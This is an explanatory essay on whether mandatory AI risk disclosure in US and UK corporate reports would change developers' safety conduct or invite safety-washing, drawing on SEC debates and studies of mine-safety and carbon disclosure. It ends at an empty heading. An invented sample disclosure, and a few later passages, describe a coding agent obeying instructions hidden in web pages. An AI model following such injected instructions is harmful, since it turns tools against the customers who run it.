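# Mandatory AI risk disclosure in corporate reports: would it change what developers do or encourage safety-washing?

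## What companies must say about AI risk today

Mandatory AI risk disclosure legally requires companies to describe, in public documents, how artificial intelligence (AI) could harm them or how their use or development of it could harm others. Supporters expect AI developers to take more care once investors, customers and regulators can read about the risks, while critics expect generic or reassuring text. Neither the United States nor Britain has an AI-specific rule for annual reports, but both have older, general duties to report business risks, which cover AI when it matters enough to the business.

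### The filings

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what public companies tell investors. Its Regulation S-K, which dates from the early 1980s, governs the narrative parts of a filing, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains. The central filing is the annual report, Form 10-K, which contains audited accounts, a description of the business, management's discussion of the results and, under Item 1A, a list of risk factors that could harm the company or the value of its securities. Quarterly reports update this list.

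A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company to potential buyers and lists its risk factors. This is often the first such list the company has published.

A company files a Form 8-K, normally within four business days, when something on a fixed list happens, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. Since late 2023 the list has included cybersecurity incidents that the company judges material. The list has no entry for AI incidents, so an AI failure appears on an 8-K only if it fits another entry or the company chooses to report it.

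The British counterpart to Item 1A is in the strategic report, a part of the annual report that the Companies Act 2006 requires of large companies. In it, the directors review the business and describe its principal risks and uncertainties. The word "principal" means they have to choose the risks that matter most, whereas a 10-K may list dozens. The UK's corporate governance code also expects listed companies to explain how they manage those risks. American risk factors usually describe only the hazard, because a warning, unlike a reassurance, protects the company in court.

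### Material, narrative, boilerplate

Nearly all of these duties depend on whether a fact is material, which the company itself judges first. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, restated this test in a March 2026 speech, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. The test concerns harm to investors, so if someone uses a company's model to commit a crime, the crime counts to the extent that it costs the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude, so even a small chance of a liability large enough to ruin the company may be material.

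Risk factors are narrative disclosure, meaning a required description in words, as opposed to a required figure. Their standard defect is boilerplate: text so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report. An invented specimen:

> Our use of artificial intelligence may expose us to operational, legal and reputational risks that could adversely affect our business.

Substantive disclosure names a specific mechanism of harm and concrete controls, systems or targets. This sentence is invented too:

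> Our coding agent can run commands on customers' servers. In March it followed instructions hidden in web pages in 4 of 200 tests, so we now confine it to an isolated machine and will not release a version that fails more than 1 test in 200.

Readers can act on the second sentence. A customer can ask for the isolated machine, and a year later an investor can ask for the current failure rate.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the US rule on the content of risk factors, requires companies to disclose material risks and advises against generic ones. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* explains that a company must put any risk that would apply to every issuer at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors", and must add a summary of no more than two pages if the section exceeds fifteen. The law firm also warns against writing that something "may"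 happen when it already has, because shareholders have sued over such statements.

These rules have not kept the sections short. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets*, a February 2026 speech, Atkins recalled voting as a commissioner in 2005 to extend risk factors from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on the risks that most worried management. Risk factors are now, on average, one of the longest sections of the 10-K. The SEC added the summary requirement in 2020, hoping it would push companies below fifteen pages. Some companies did cut the section, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

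Atkins blames litigation. US law has a safe harbour that protects companies' forward-looking statements when meaningful warnings accompany them, and courts have developed a similar doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Every extra warning may therefore help a company defend itself against a future shareholder suit, while a useless one does it almost no harm. As a result, American risk factors usually err by raising alarm indiscriminately. Reassurance is more likely to appear in the description of the business, in marketing or in a developer's own safety publications.

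### Safety-washing and AI-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer than its practices justify. For example, a developer would be safety-washing if it announced that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date. AI-washing means overstating how much AI a company uses or how well it works, such as when a fund manager claims to pick stocks with machine learning but a person picks them using a spreadsheet.

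Most enforcement so far concerns AI-washing. The SEC actions that Gunderson Dettmer mentions were over false or exaggerated claims about AI in a company's products and services. These cases are a weak guide to how regulators would treat safety-washing. An investigator can settle many AI-washing cases by checking whether the software exists and does what the company advertised, but would need an accepted standard of rigour to show that "rigorous testing" was not rigorous. False safety claims can also endanger people who never dealt with the company, whereas AI-washing mostly cheats investors and customers.

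### How to tell whether a rule changed anything

A disclosure rule has a real effect if it causes a change in what a company does, as opposed to what it says. Economists often look for one with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in companies under a rule with the change in similar companies outside it. Suppose a rule obliges some developers to describe their safety testing, and a researcher counts the average days of testing before each release:

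- Companies under the rule: 20 days before it, 32 days after it, a change of +12.
- Similar companies outside it: 16 days before, 23 days after, a change of +7.

The estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5 days. Looking only at the covered companies would overstate it at 12 days, because testing was also growing at the other companies. Comparing the two groups only after the rule took effect would overstate it at 9 days, because a 4-day gap already existed before the rule.

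The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly. The estimate is too high if lawmakers aimed the rule at companies already under pressure to test more, and too low if companies outside the rule copied those inside it.

### The dispute at the SEC

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress set up in the Dodd-Frank Act to advise the agency, made a non-binding recommendation that the SEC spell out what companies must say about AI. The committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record fourteen votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reported that the draft drew in part on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school.

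Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the three parts of the committee's recommendation. Companies would define "artificial intelligence", in their own words or with a definition from a US statute or the federal standards institute. They would disclose how the board oversees AI deployment, if it does. They would also report, where material, how they deploy AI and what effects it has, treating internal operations (job cuts, retraining, financial reporting, cybersecurity) and consumers separately. An airline, for instance, might explain how AI influences its ticket prices. The committee wanted these disclosures included in existing items of Regulation S-K, and wanted companies to have up to a year to prepare.

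The best argument for the proposal is that it would show investors which companies have no board oversight of AI. The committee found current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", and cited a count in which only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about such oversight. An investor reading one of the other reports cannot tell whether the board does nothing or did not think its work worth mentioning. If every company had to describe whatever oversight it has, investors could take silence to mean that there is none. Definitions would also help investors, because two companies may both report savings from AI when one has installed a chatbot and the other has relabelled its old forecasting software.

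Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, answered the same day that investors can rely on the existing rules. A company must already disclose if AI affects its results, poses a material risk to an investment or forms a material part of its business model. He urged the agency to "resist the temptation" to write a new requirement for every "new thing". A good argument for this position is that a materiality standard needs no update when the technology changes and adjusts to each company. A business that barely uses AI can leave it out, while one whose survival depends on AI has to write about it at length. A checklist makes the first company produce filler and lets the second stop once it has filled in the boxes. In the March speech Atkins added that a large number of line items can obscure what matters.

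His fellow commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda had other objections. The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of directors and officers, quotes Peirce asking why disclosure should be uniform when companies' use of AI is not. She also feared that a question about board oversight "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function". Uyeda warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI", as Gunderson Dettmer reports. Both assume that disclosure rules change conduct, and they object for that reason. Atkins made the argument more general in his February speech, saying that rules requiring a company to adopt a practice or explain why it has not can work as mandates. He called this "regulation by shaming". These objections may encourage anyone who wants disclosure to change developers' behaviour, but the change Peirce predicts is a superfluous oversight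 function, which would not make models safer.

Atkins's claim that principles-based rules "have stood the test of time" is hard to reconcile with his own account of risk factors. Item 105 is such a rule. It rests on materiality and discourages generic text, yet companies following it have produced the bloat he criticizes. He may well be right that litigation is the cause. If so, materiality alone does not make companies write specifically, and the same lawyers would draft the disclosures under the committee's new items. The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests, since the third part of the committee's proposal already covers only material effects.

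Kevin LaCroix, who writes The D&O Diary, thought the proposal was a useful guide to good practice but incomplete. It calls for companies to disclose the effects of deploying AI, but does not expressly call for them to disclose the risks. It also covers only a company's own deployment, although AI deployed by competitors, customers, suppliers or regulators may harm the company too. He cites a suit in which Reddit shareholders allege that the company played down the harm to its business from AI deployed by Google.

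Both omissions matter more for AI developers than for the ordinary companies LaCroix had in mind. Much of the harm a developer's model can do occurs when other people use it. A developer could also meet all three parts of the recommendation without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities. State laws on frontier AI have begun to address such testing.

### What has happened since

The SEC has not taken up the recommendation. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called it "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), but Crowell & Moring noted that by the end of that month the commission would have three Republican members, two vacancies and no Democrats. In January 2026 Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by 13 April. In his statement *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he said the aim was to remove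 immaterial disclosure.

The February speech suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. Under the first, the SEC or the company would publish a standing list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters and geopolitical trouble, and annual reports would refer to it. Under the second, a new safe harbour would protect a company from liability for failing to disclose the impact of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Foley & Lardner observed in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) that courts could read "most companies" in different ways. A general warning about AI regulation might well belong on the common list, with little loss to readers. The chance that a developer's own model causes a disaster does not belong there, yet a developer could argue that the safe harbour covers a widely publicised AI accident because it was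 likely to affect most companies.

Companies asked for new safe harbours under the SEC's plan to trim risk disclosures, while investors wanted robust disclosure kept, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). Both thought that companies' willingness to shorten their disclosures would depend on the treatment of safe harbours. Corporate Compliance Insights doubted that a common list alone would shorten disclosures, because companies would still want detailed warnings as a defence in fraud suits.

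No formal proposal on risk factors appears to have followed by early December 2026. BCLP's *SEC 2026 Regulatory Agenda Continues Focus on Easing Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reported that the SEC's July agenda included a "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", tentatively dated October. The SEC's next proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), came on 13 November. It covers executives' pay and does not change Item 105. Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring AI risk disclosure in annual reports either.

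An SEC proposal of 19 May 2026 on company size could matter more. It would reserve the fullest disclosure duties for "large accelerated filers", redefined as companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million, and at least 60 months of reporting. It would also abolish the middle class of "accelerated filers", making every other company a "non-accelerated filer". Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*, explains that these companies would get the lighter rules that now apply to smaller companies and would not need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. According to Mondaq, the SEC estimates that non-accelerated filers would make up 80.8% of public companies, up from 64.6% today. A newly listed AI developer would be a non-accelerated filer for five years, whatever its size.

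Form 10-K currently exempts smaller reporting companies from Item 1A, the risk factors section. If the SEC extends that exemption along with the others, such a developer would have to publish risk factors in its prospectus but could omit them from its annual reports until the five years ended. Many developers would probably keep them anyway because they offer protection in court.

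## Deciding whose reaction is supposed to change the developer's conduct

The risk factors a developer discloses affect safety only if somebody acts on them. That could be an investor who sells, a customer who buys elsewhere, or a manager who discovers while preparing the filing that nobody ran a test. Whoever drafts a disclosure rule has to decide early which of these people it is meant for, because they need different information. A failure rate that helps a bank's software buyer may mean little to a fund manager, and a warning that satisfies a securities lawyer may be useless to both.

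### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined eight American disclosure systems and described how such systems work as an "action cycle" with six parts:

1. Lawmakers create a duty to disclose.
2. Companies publish information they had kept to themselves.
3. Users notice it and consider what it means for them.
4. Users act differently.
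5. Companies notice the reaction and interpret it.
6. Companies change what they do.

Suppose a developer has to publish how often its coding agent obeys malicious instructions. A bank sees the figure and gives its contract to a rival, the developer's sales team learns why, and its engineers fix the agent. But if the bank leaves without giving a reason, the developer may decide that its price was too high and lower it instead of fixing the agent.

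Fung and colleagues found that people use information when it serves their goals, they understand it, and it reaches them in a convenient form as they decide. Diners in Los Angeles County see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window before they go in. Hospital report cards work less well because most patients follow their doctor's advice instead, and emergencies leave no time to compare hospitals. For an AI developer's customers, a 10-K is closer to the hospital report card, because it comes out once a year and the developer may release several models in between.

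People can also react to a disclosure in ways that don't serve its purpose. Nutrition labels were meant to reduce heart disease, but a shopper may use one to choose cookies that are low in calories and high in saturated fat. Likewise, an investor who learns that a developer tests each model for three months may move their money to a faster rival.

In a later study of eighteen policies, *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) concluded that disclosure can improve markets but is frequently ineffective or counterproductive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) went further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, arguing that failure is inherent in the technique because success requires a long series of unlikely achievements by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. Arithmetic supports their argument, since six independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only about 26%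 of the time. They later expanded the article into a book, and in their summary of it for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they wrote, "If disclosure could work, it would be working now." A reply in The Regulatory Review accused them of overreaching and of ignoring the many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

Their main examples are borrowers, patients and suspects under arrest, who face an unfamiliar choice with no training. Professional investors and regulators read filings for a living, so the argument about confused readers applies to them only weakly. The argument about disclosers, who must interpret the duty and assemble the data, and who may resist, applies fully to AI developers. So does the warning that disclosure mandates can displace better regulation. A legislature that has made developers describe their risks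 can tell voters it has dealt with AI, and a study of the disclosure rule would not account for the stricter law it displaced.

### Who might react

Investors are the official audience of a securities filing, and they influence a developer through its cost of capital. If they decide the company is riskier than they thought, they pay less for its shares. A developer that sells new shares for $5bn would receive $100m less if the price were 2% lower, and that $100m could pay for a good deal of safety work. A lower price can change the developer's conduct only if it needs outside money and its managers can connect the price with a missing safeguard. The risk must also fall on the company. Shareholders collect the profits of an early release but can lose no more than their shares if the model causes a disaster, so some of them may prefer to take that risk. Big index funds are a partial exception,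 since a disaster would also damage their other holdings.

A customer can react faster, by cancelling a contract or refusing to sign one, but only if a rival product is about as good and the customer bears the risk. A bank will care whether an agent leaks its clients' data, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Business customers look more promising than consumers because many already have staff who vet suppliers and can add a published failure rate to their checks.

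Disclosure can work through employees only if they are able to leave or to change things from inside. Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous workplace substances had little impact, partly because workers could do neither. Senior AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most factory workers. They also tend to know more about the models than any filing contains, so disclosure helps them mainly by creating a public promise. An engineer who knows the company skipped a test can point to the sentence claiming it runs the test. But this is of little use unless the engineer is protected from dismissal and somebody outside the company has the power to investigate.

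Regulators can use a filing to decide which developers to inspect, even if the market doesn't react to it. To do this, they need staff who understand the conduct it describes, a standard for what counts as too dangerous, and authority over that conduct. The SEC, for example, does not license AI models.

Investors can sue a developer if a statement it published was false or misleading and cost them money. This discourages lies about safety but does much less to discourage poor safety practices. If a developer truthfully reports that it does not test for some dangerous ability, investors have no false statement to sue over, even if skipping the test is reckless.

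Developers may compare themselves with their rivals and try to avoid ranking last. But they need figures that measure the same thing in the same way, and narrative disclosure seldom provides them. The comparison can also lower standards. A company that tests for twenty days may decide that ten is enough if it learns that its competitors test for ten.

The remaining way disclosure could change conduct is through the developer's own managers, even if nobody outside reads the report. To report how many serious incidents occurred, someone has to define a serious incident, ask each team for its count and take the total to an executive. The executive may not have known the number before and may want it lower next year. This works only if the rule requires facts the company would not otherwise collect, because managers learn nothing from an answer the legal department can write by editing last year's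 text. The people who collect the facts must also be able to reach someone with power over releases.

Fung and colleagues give some support to this route. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. They attribute this to managers anticipating how customers, employees or investors would react, so it does not prove that gathering the data was enough by itself. But it suggests that a rule can work before anyone reads the first report, as long as managers expect a reaction.

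Investors are a natural audience for disclosures about risks to the company, but a poor one for harm to other people. Business customers, regulators and an AI developer's own managers seem more likely to change its conduct, and all three need details about tests and incidents.

### When silence counts as bad news

In theory, readers could make developers disclose risks without any rule, by assuming the worst about those who stay silent. Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them and cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller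 writes "at least six" on the label, they should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

The same reasoning works with many sellers. The one with the best product discloses its quality to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average of those still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing.

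AI safety meets these conditions poorly. Grossman contrasted a count of apples, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can readily verify because "best" has no precise meaning. "We test our models rigorously" is the same kind of claim as the doctor's. Careful and careless developers can both publish it, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

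He offered warranties as a substitute. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can easily see when it breaks down. A manufacturer can therefore promise to pay for breakdowns, which costs less if its cars are good. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if its agent deletes their files. Warranties would not work for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have been customers and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

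Unravelling can fail even where claims are easy to check. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 212 students at New York University play 45 rounds of a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher one. In theory, only a player with a 1 should stay silent, but players with a 2 revealed it only 40.8% of the time. They lost nothing by hiding it, because guesses after silence averaged 2.02, although the hidden numbers averaged 1.58.

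Students playing for small sums may behave differently from fund managers, but disclosure in this game was free and lying was impossible, conditions that readers of safety reports can't count on. Guesses improved when players learned how often others had revealed each number, and play moved towards complete unravelling in an additional experiment that gave full feedback after every round. A regulator would struggle to copy either remedy because it would first have to find out what the silent companies were hiding.

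Jin and colleagues also list reasons for silence that other economists have proposed, two of which fit AI developers well. A seller may avoid collecting data so as not to face demands for it later, as a developer might by never testing for an ability it would rather not find. Or a seller with good results may keep quiet because publishing them this year would make silence conspicuous in a bad year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a company may stay silent when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, news that a developer delayed a model for safety testing might please a regulator but alarm a shareholder.

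A mandate helps most when readers can see what a developer has left out. A developer required to "describe material AI risks" can write two pages that omit its test results, and readers cannot tell whether it had any. If the rule requires the developer to report how many times outside testers got past the model's safeguards, readers can easily see when the number is missing.

### Why lawyers prefer long, general warnings

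In its first guidance on risk factors, in 1964, the SEC asked sellers of speculative securities for "short, concise paragraphs", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Companies have had a good reason to write at length since at least 1995, when Congress created the safe harbour that is now *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code. The safe harbour blocks private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as such and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors suing cannot prove that an executive officer made or approved it with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

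The statute joins these conditions with "or", so the warnings may be enough on their own. Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that they are a complete defence even for someone who knew a projection was false. He also notes that the SEC has urged a narrower approach that would consider what the company knew about past facts. The warnings also help the defendant early in a case, because a judge must consider undisputed warnings when deciding whether to dismiss it.

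The safe harbour for forward-looking statements covers management's plans for its products, so a developer that says "We intend to test every model before release" can protect that statement by warning that testing may be incomplete. The safe harbour does not cover reports of past fact, such as "We tested every model released last year", so a developer takes less legal risk by promising tests than by reporting them.

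Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Law that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy", because investors cannot later claim that they weren't warned. But a specific admission increases the developer's legal risk. If a developer writes that its agent followed hidden instructions in 4 of 200 tests, and an attacker later uses such instructions to rob a customer, the investors' lawyers will quote that disclosure to show that management knew about the weakness and released the agent anyway.

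Pure boilerplate is not safe either, because the statute requires warnings to be "meaningful". The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) argues that courts may give no credit to broad warnings about AI, and that a warning repeated unchanged every year may suggest that the harm has already happened. Its publisher is a law firm that represents investors, so it has an interest in this reading, but the wording of the statute supports the point about specificity. A cautious lawyer would therefore name many hazards and reveal little about how the company handles them. Such a disclosure can mention data theft, hidden instructions and misuse by criminals but leave out every test result.

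The safe harbour does not apply to enforcement by the SEC or to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a developer selling shares for the first time cannot rely on it for the forecasts in its prospectus. Warnings in the prospectus may still protect the developer under the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

### Policies that stay on paper

Even if a disclosure rule survives legal challenge and a developer publishes a detailed, accurate account of its safety committee, testing policy and responsible officer, its engineers may still work as they did before. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. Their examples include safety departments and no-smoking signs, which protect a company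 from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rules.

When an official procedure gets in the way of the work, an organisation would lose efficiency by enforcing it strictly and support by openly abandoning it. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations usually keep the procedure and avoid checking whether anyone follows it. Managers leave the details to professionals and set vague goals. Hospitals count the patients they treat and pay less attention to how many they cure. Outsiders often cooperate, as when an accrediting body accepts credentials at face value.

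None of this requires dishonesty. The committee's members may believe in their work, and Meyer and Rowan thought such commitment could lead people to do a good job informally. Their essay offers a theory with illustrations and does not measure how common decoupling is. But they expected it most where output is hard to appraise, such as in research and development units. A safety team's output is especially hard to appraise because its best result is an accident that did not happen.

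Decoupling would produce the "superfluous AI oversight function" that Commissioner Peirce feared a question about boards would create. The danger is greatest when a rule requires a company to disclose whether it has a committee or a policy. It is smaller when the company must disclose which releases the committee delayed last year and why, since a company whose committee has no influence would have to report no delays. There could also be an innocent explanation for having no delays, so someone would still need to investigate.

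### When words are cheaper than a safeguard

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that costs $40m (all figures here are invented). Without it, the developer can still write, at almost no cost, that it has "appropriate safeguards". If a journalist, a former employee or an accident exposes the safeguard's absence, lost customers and a lower share price cost the company $300m. Separately, there is a 1% chance that a regulator fines it $1m for the misleading text.

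| | 5% chance of exposure | 30% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from exposure | $15m | $90m |
| Expected fine | $0.01m | $0.01m |
| Expected cost of words alone | $15.01m | $90.01m |
| Cost of the safeguard | $40m | $40m |

If the chance of exposure is 5%, the developer saves about $25m by relying on words instead of installing the safeguard. If the chance is 30%, installing the safeguard saves about $50m. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 13.3%.

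The fine hardly matters, because even if the regulator caught every offender, the expected cost at a 5% chance of exposure would rise only to $16m. If the chance of a fine stayed at 1%, the regulator would have to charge about $2.5bn for fines alone to make the safeguard worthwhile. Raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 14% would also make it worthwhile. The developer's wording affects that chance, because "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to disprove than "an isolated machine for every agent". So vague text, besides being cheap to write, lowers the expected cost of having no safeguard.

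The model leaves out the option of admitting that the safeguard is missing, which would lose the developer some customers but avoid a scandal. It assumes that the safeguard works perfectly, that managers know the odds, and that they care only about money. Some managers would pay for the safeguard anyway because they do not want to hurt anyone. Others might skip it at 30% because they expect to leave before the truth comes out.

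Competition between developers changes the calculation more. If installing the safeguard delays a release by two months and rivals take $60m of business as a result, the safeguard costs $100m in total, and falsely claiming to have it becomes cheaper even at a 30% chance of exposure. A law requiring every developer to install the safeguard would remove much of that disadvantage, but one that only requires them to describe their safeguards leaves it in place, unless customers care enough about the descriptions to wait for the delayed release.

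The model also includes only the developer's losses. Suppose going without the safeguard creates a 1% chance of $20bn in damage to people who have no dealings with the company. Their expected loss is $200m, so society would gain from the $40m safeguard at either chance of exposure, but the developer would still skip it if that chance were 5%. These people have no contract to cancel and no shares to sell, so a report aimed at customers and investors gives them little influence unless a regulator, court or legislature acts on it for them.

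## Requiring figures: disclosure rules that changed conduct

A developer can write "appropriate safeguards" whether or not it has any, but to report how many serious incidents it had last year, it must either count them or make up a number. Economists have studied several rules that require figures, mostly in mining and heavy industry. In the best of these studies, the harm fell by roughly a tenth relative to similar companies or places not covered by the rule. But in one case, companies seem to have moved much of the harm to plants that did not have to report.

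### Mine safety in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 includes a section on mines. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a company that files with the SEC and operates a mine must list its safety violations and mining deaths in its periodic reports. It must also file a Form 8-K when it receives certain orders from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Most of the required content is numerical. According to Keller and Heckman's *SEC Unveils New Dodd-Frank Mine Safety Disclosure Requirements*, companies give totals for each mine, including deaths, citations for serious violations, and fines that inspectors have proposed, even those the company is contesting.

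Anyone could already find these facts on MSHA's website, so any effect of the rule must come from where the facts appeared and not from their being new. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports their finding that the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity at the covered mines fell by 0.9%, as one would expect if the owners had slowed work to make it safer.

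Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, adds that the sample included 151 SEC-registered owners and that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection. Fewer or shorter inspections alone would therefore not produce the result. Having both outcomes also helps, because mine operators report injuries and might hide some of them, while government inspectors write the citations.

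The comparison group is the weaker part of the design. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to the listed company Massey Energy, killed 29 miners. Other listed mining companies may have become more careful after that even without the disclosure rule, in which case the study overstates the rule's effect.

Investors' reactions strengthen the case that the rule changed conduct. MSHA issues an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. When a company disclosed one on a Form 8-K as well as through MSHA's website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the order appeared on the website alone, a difference of $70m for a company worth $5bn. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much, and funds devoted to socially responsible investing reacted especially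 strongly. Chicago Booth reports that Christensen and his colleagues called SEC forms "the billboards of the financial community". Many investors may not have known that MSHA's database existed, or may have found it too hard to use.

When AI developers release a major new model, they often publish safety test results in a document called a system card. The mining study suggests that copying a few of those results into the annual report could change what developers do, even if it told the public nothing new. But government inspectors already visited the mines, applied a written standard, counted the breaches, and could impose fines and stop work. The 11% is the effect of adding publicity to that system, so it doesn't show what publicity would do when AI developers choose their own tests and count their own failures.

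### Carbon figures in Britain

Since October 2013, British listed companies have had to state their yearly greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, both in tonnes and as a ratio to some measure of activity, such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about a hundred listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their profit margins did not change significantly.

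The study's great advantage is that it used emissions data from individual factories rather than the figures in annual reports. Outside verifiers had checked these data for the EU's carbon market in the same way before and after the rule. The data were public too, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to trace each factory to its owner and add up the numbers. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also taken part in a voluntary disclosure scheme. As with the mines, the rule mainly made existing information easier to find.

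Twenty-four companies is a small group, and all of them are British, so anything else that set British companies apart in those years could affect the estimate. The 2016 vote to leave the EU is an obvious example, and the same regulations also required companies to report on other environmental matters. The data cover only European factories, so the researchers could not rule out that companies moved emissions to other continents.

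The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. A 2020 draft by Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, put the reduction at 14–18% and reported a 9% rise in production costs, but the published version no longer finds that cost increase. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and estimated a reduction of about 16%. According to Downar and colleagues, that study relied on figures companies had volunteered and on estimates by private data firms. The difference in data may not explain the whole gap, but verified data gave about half the effect, which is relevant to anyone evaluating an AI rule from developers' own figures.

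### Learning from rivals' figures

Since 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which sets no limit on emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American industrial plants in the programme, excluding power plants, with similar plants in Canada. After the EPA first published the figures in January 2012, the American plants cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Their owners' capital spending also rose, and the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where moving production abroad is difficult. Both findings suggest that the plants became cleaner rather than simply moving production elsewhere.

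Tomar's design is limited because its main comparison covers only two years before publication and two after, and American plants make up 90% of the sample. The larger Canadian plants had been disclosing their emissions since 2004, so they are a reasonable comparison for plants publishing for the first time, but they don't show how plants behave without disclosure.

The programme's timetable allowed Tomar to separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. Plants began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the public could not see the results for two years, and Tomar found no significant reduction during that time. This counts against the idea that requiring managers to collect the figures is enough to make them cut emissions, whoever reads them. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tomar had to estimate what the plants emitted before they began measuring, and plants reporting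 confidentially to a regulator with power over emissions might have responded differently than they did to the EPA.

Tomar attributes the effect of publication to benchmarking, in which managers judge their own plants against their rivals' figures. The spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31% after publication. Plants that emitted more carbon than their peers for the same output made larger cuts later, and this pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked the plants by figures that managers could have seen at the time. Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings also cut more.

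Benchmarking needs detail, and the programme often required figures for individual boilers and furnaces. The EPA received 766 letters about its proposed rules for fuel combustion. Most came from manufacturers who wanted to report only a total for each plant, and none came from investors. Tomar later found no strong evidence that investors, customers or the general public pressured the plants. The reductions were larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that managers were worried about future laws.

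AI developers might learn from each other's figures in the same way, for example by finding that a rival's agent resists hidden instructions far better than their own. But copying a more efficient rival often saves a factory fuel, whereas a developer that copies a more careful rival has to pay for more testing and release its model later. Tomar's result shows that companies in an industry can converge on better practice when doing so also saves them some money. It gives less reason to expect the same of safety work that brings no saving.

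### Pressure from neighbours and officials

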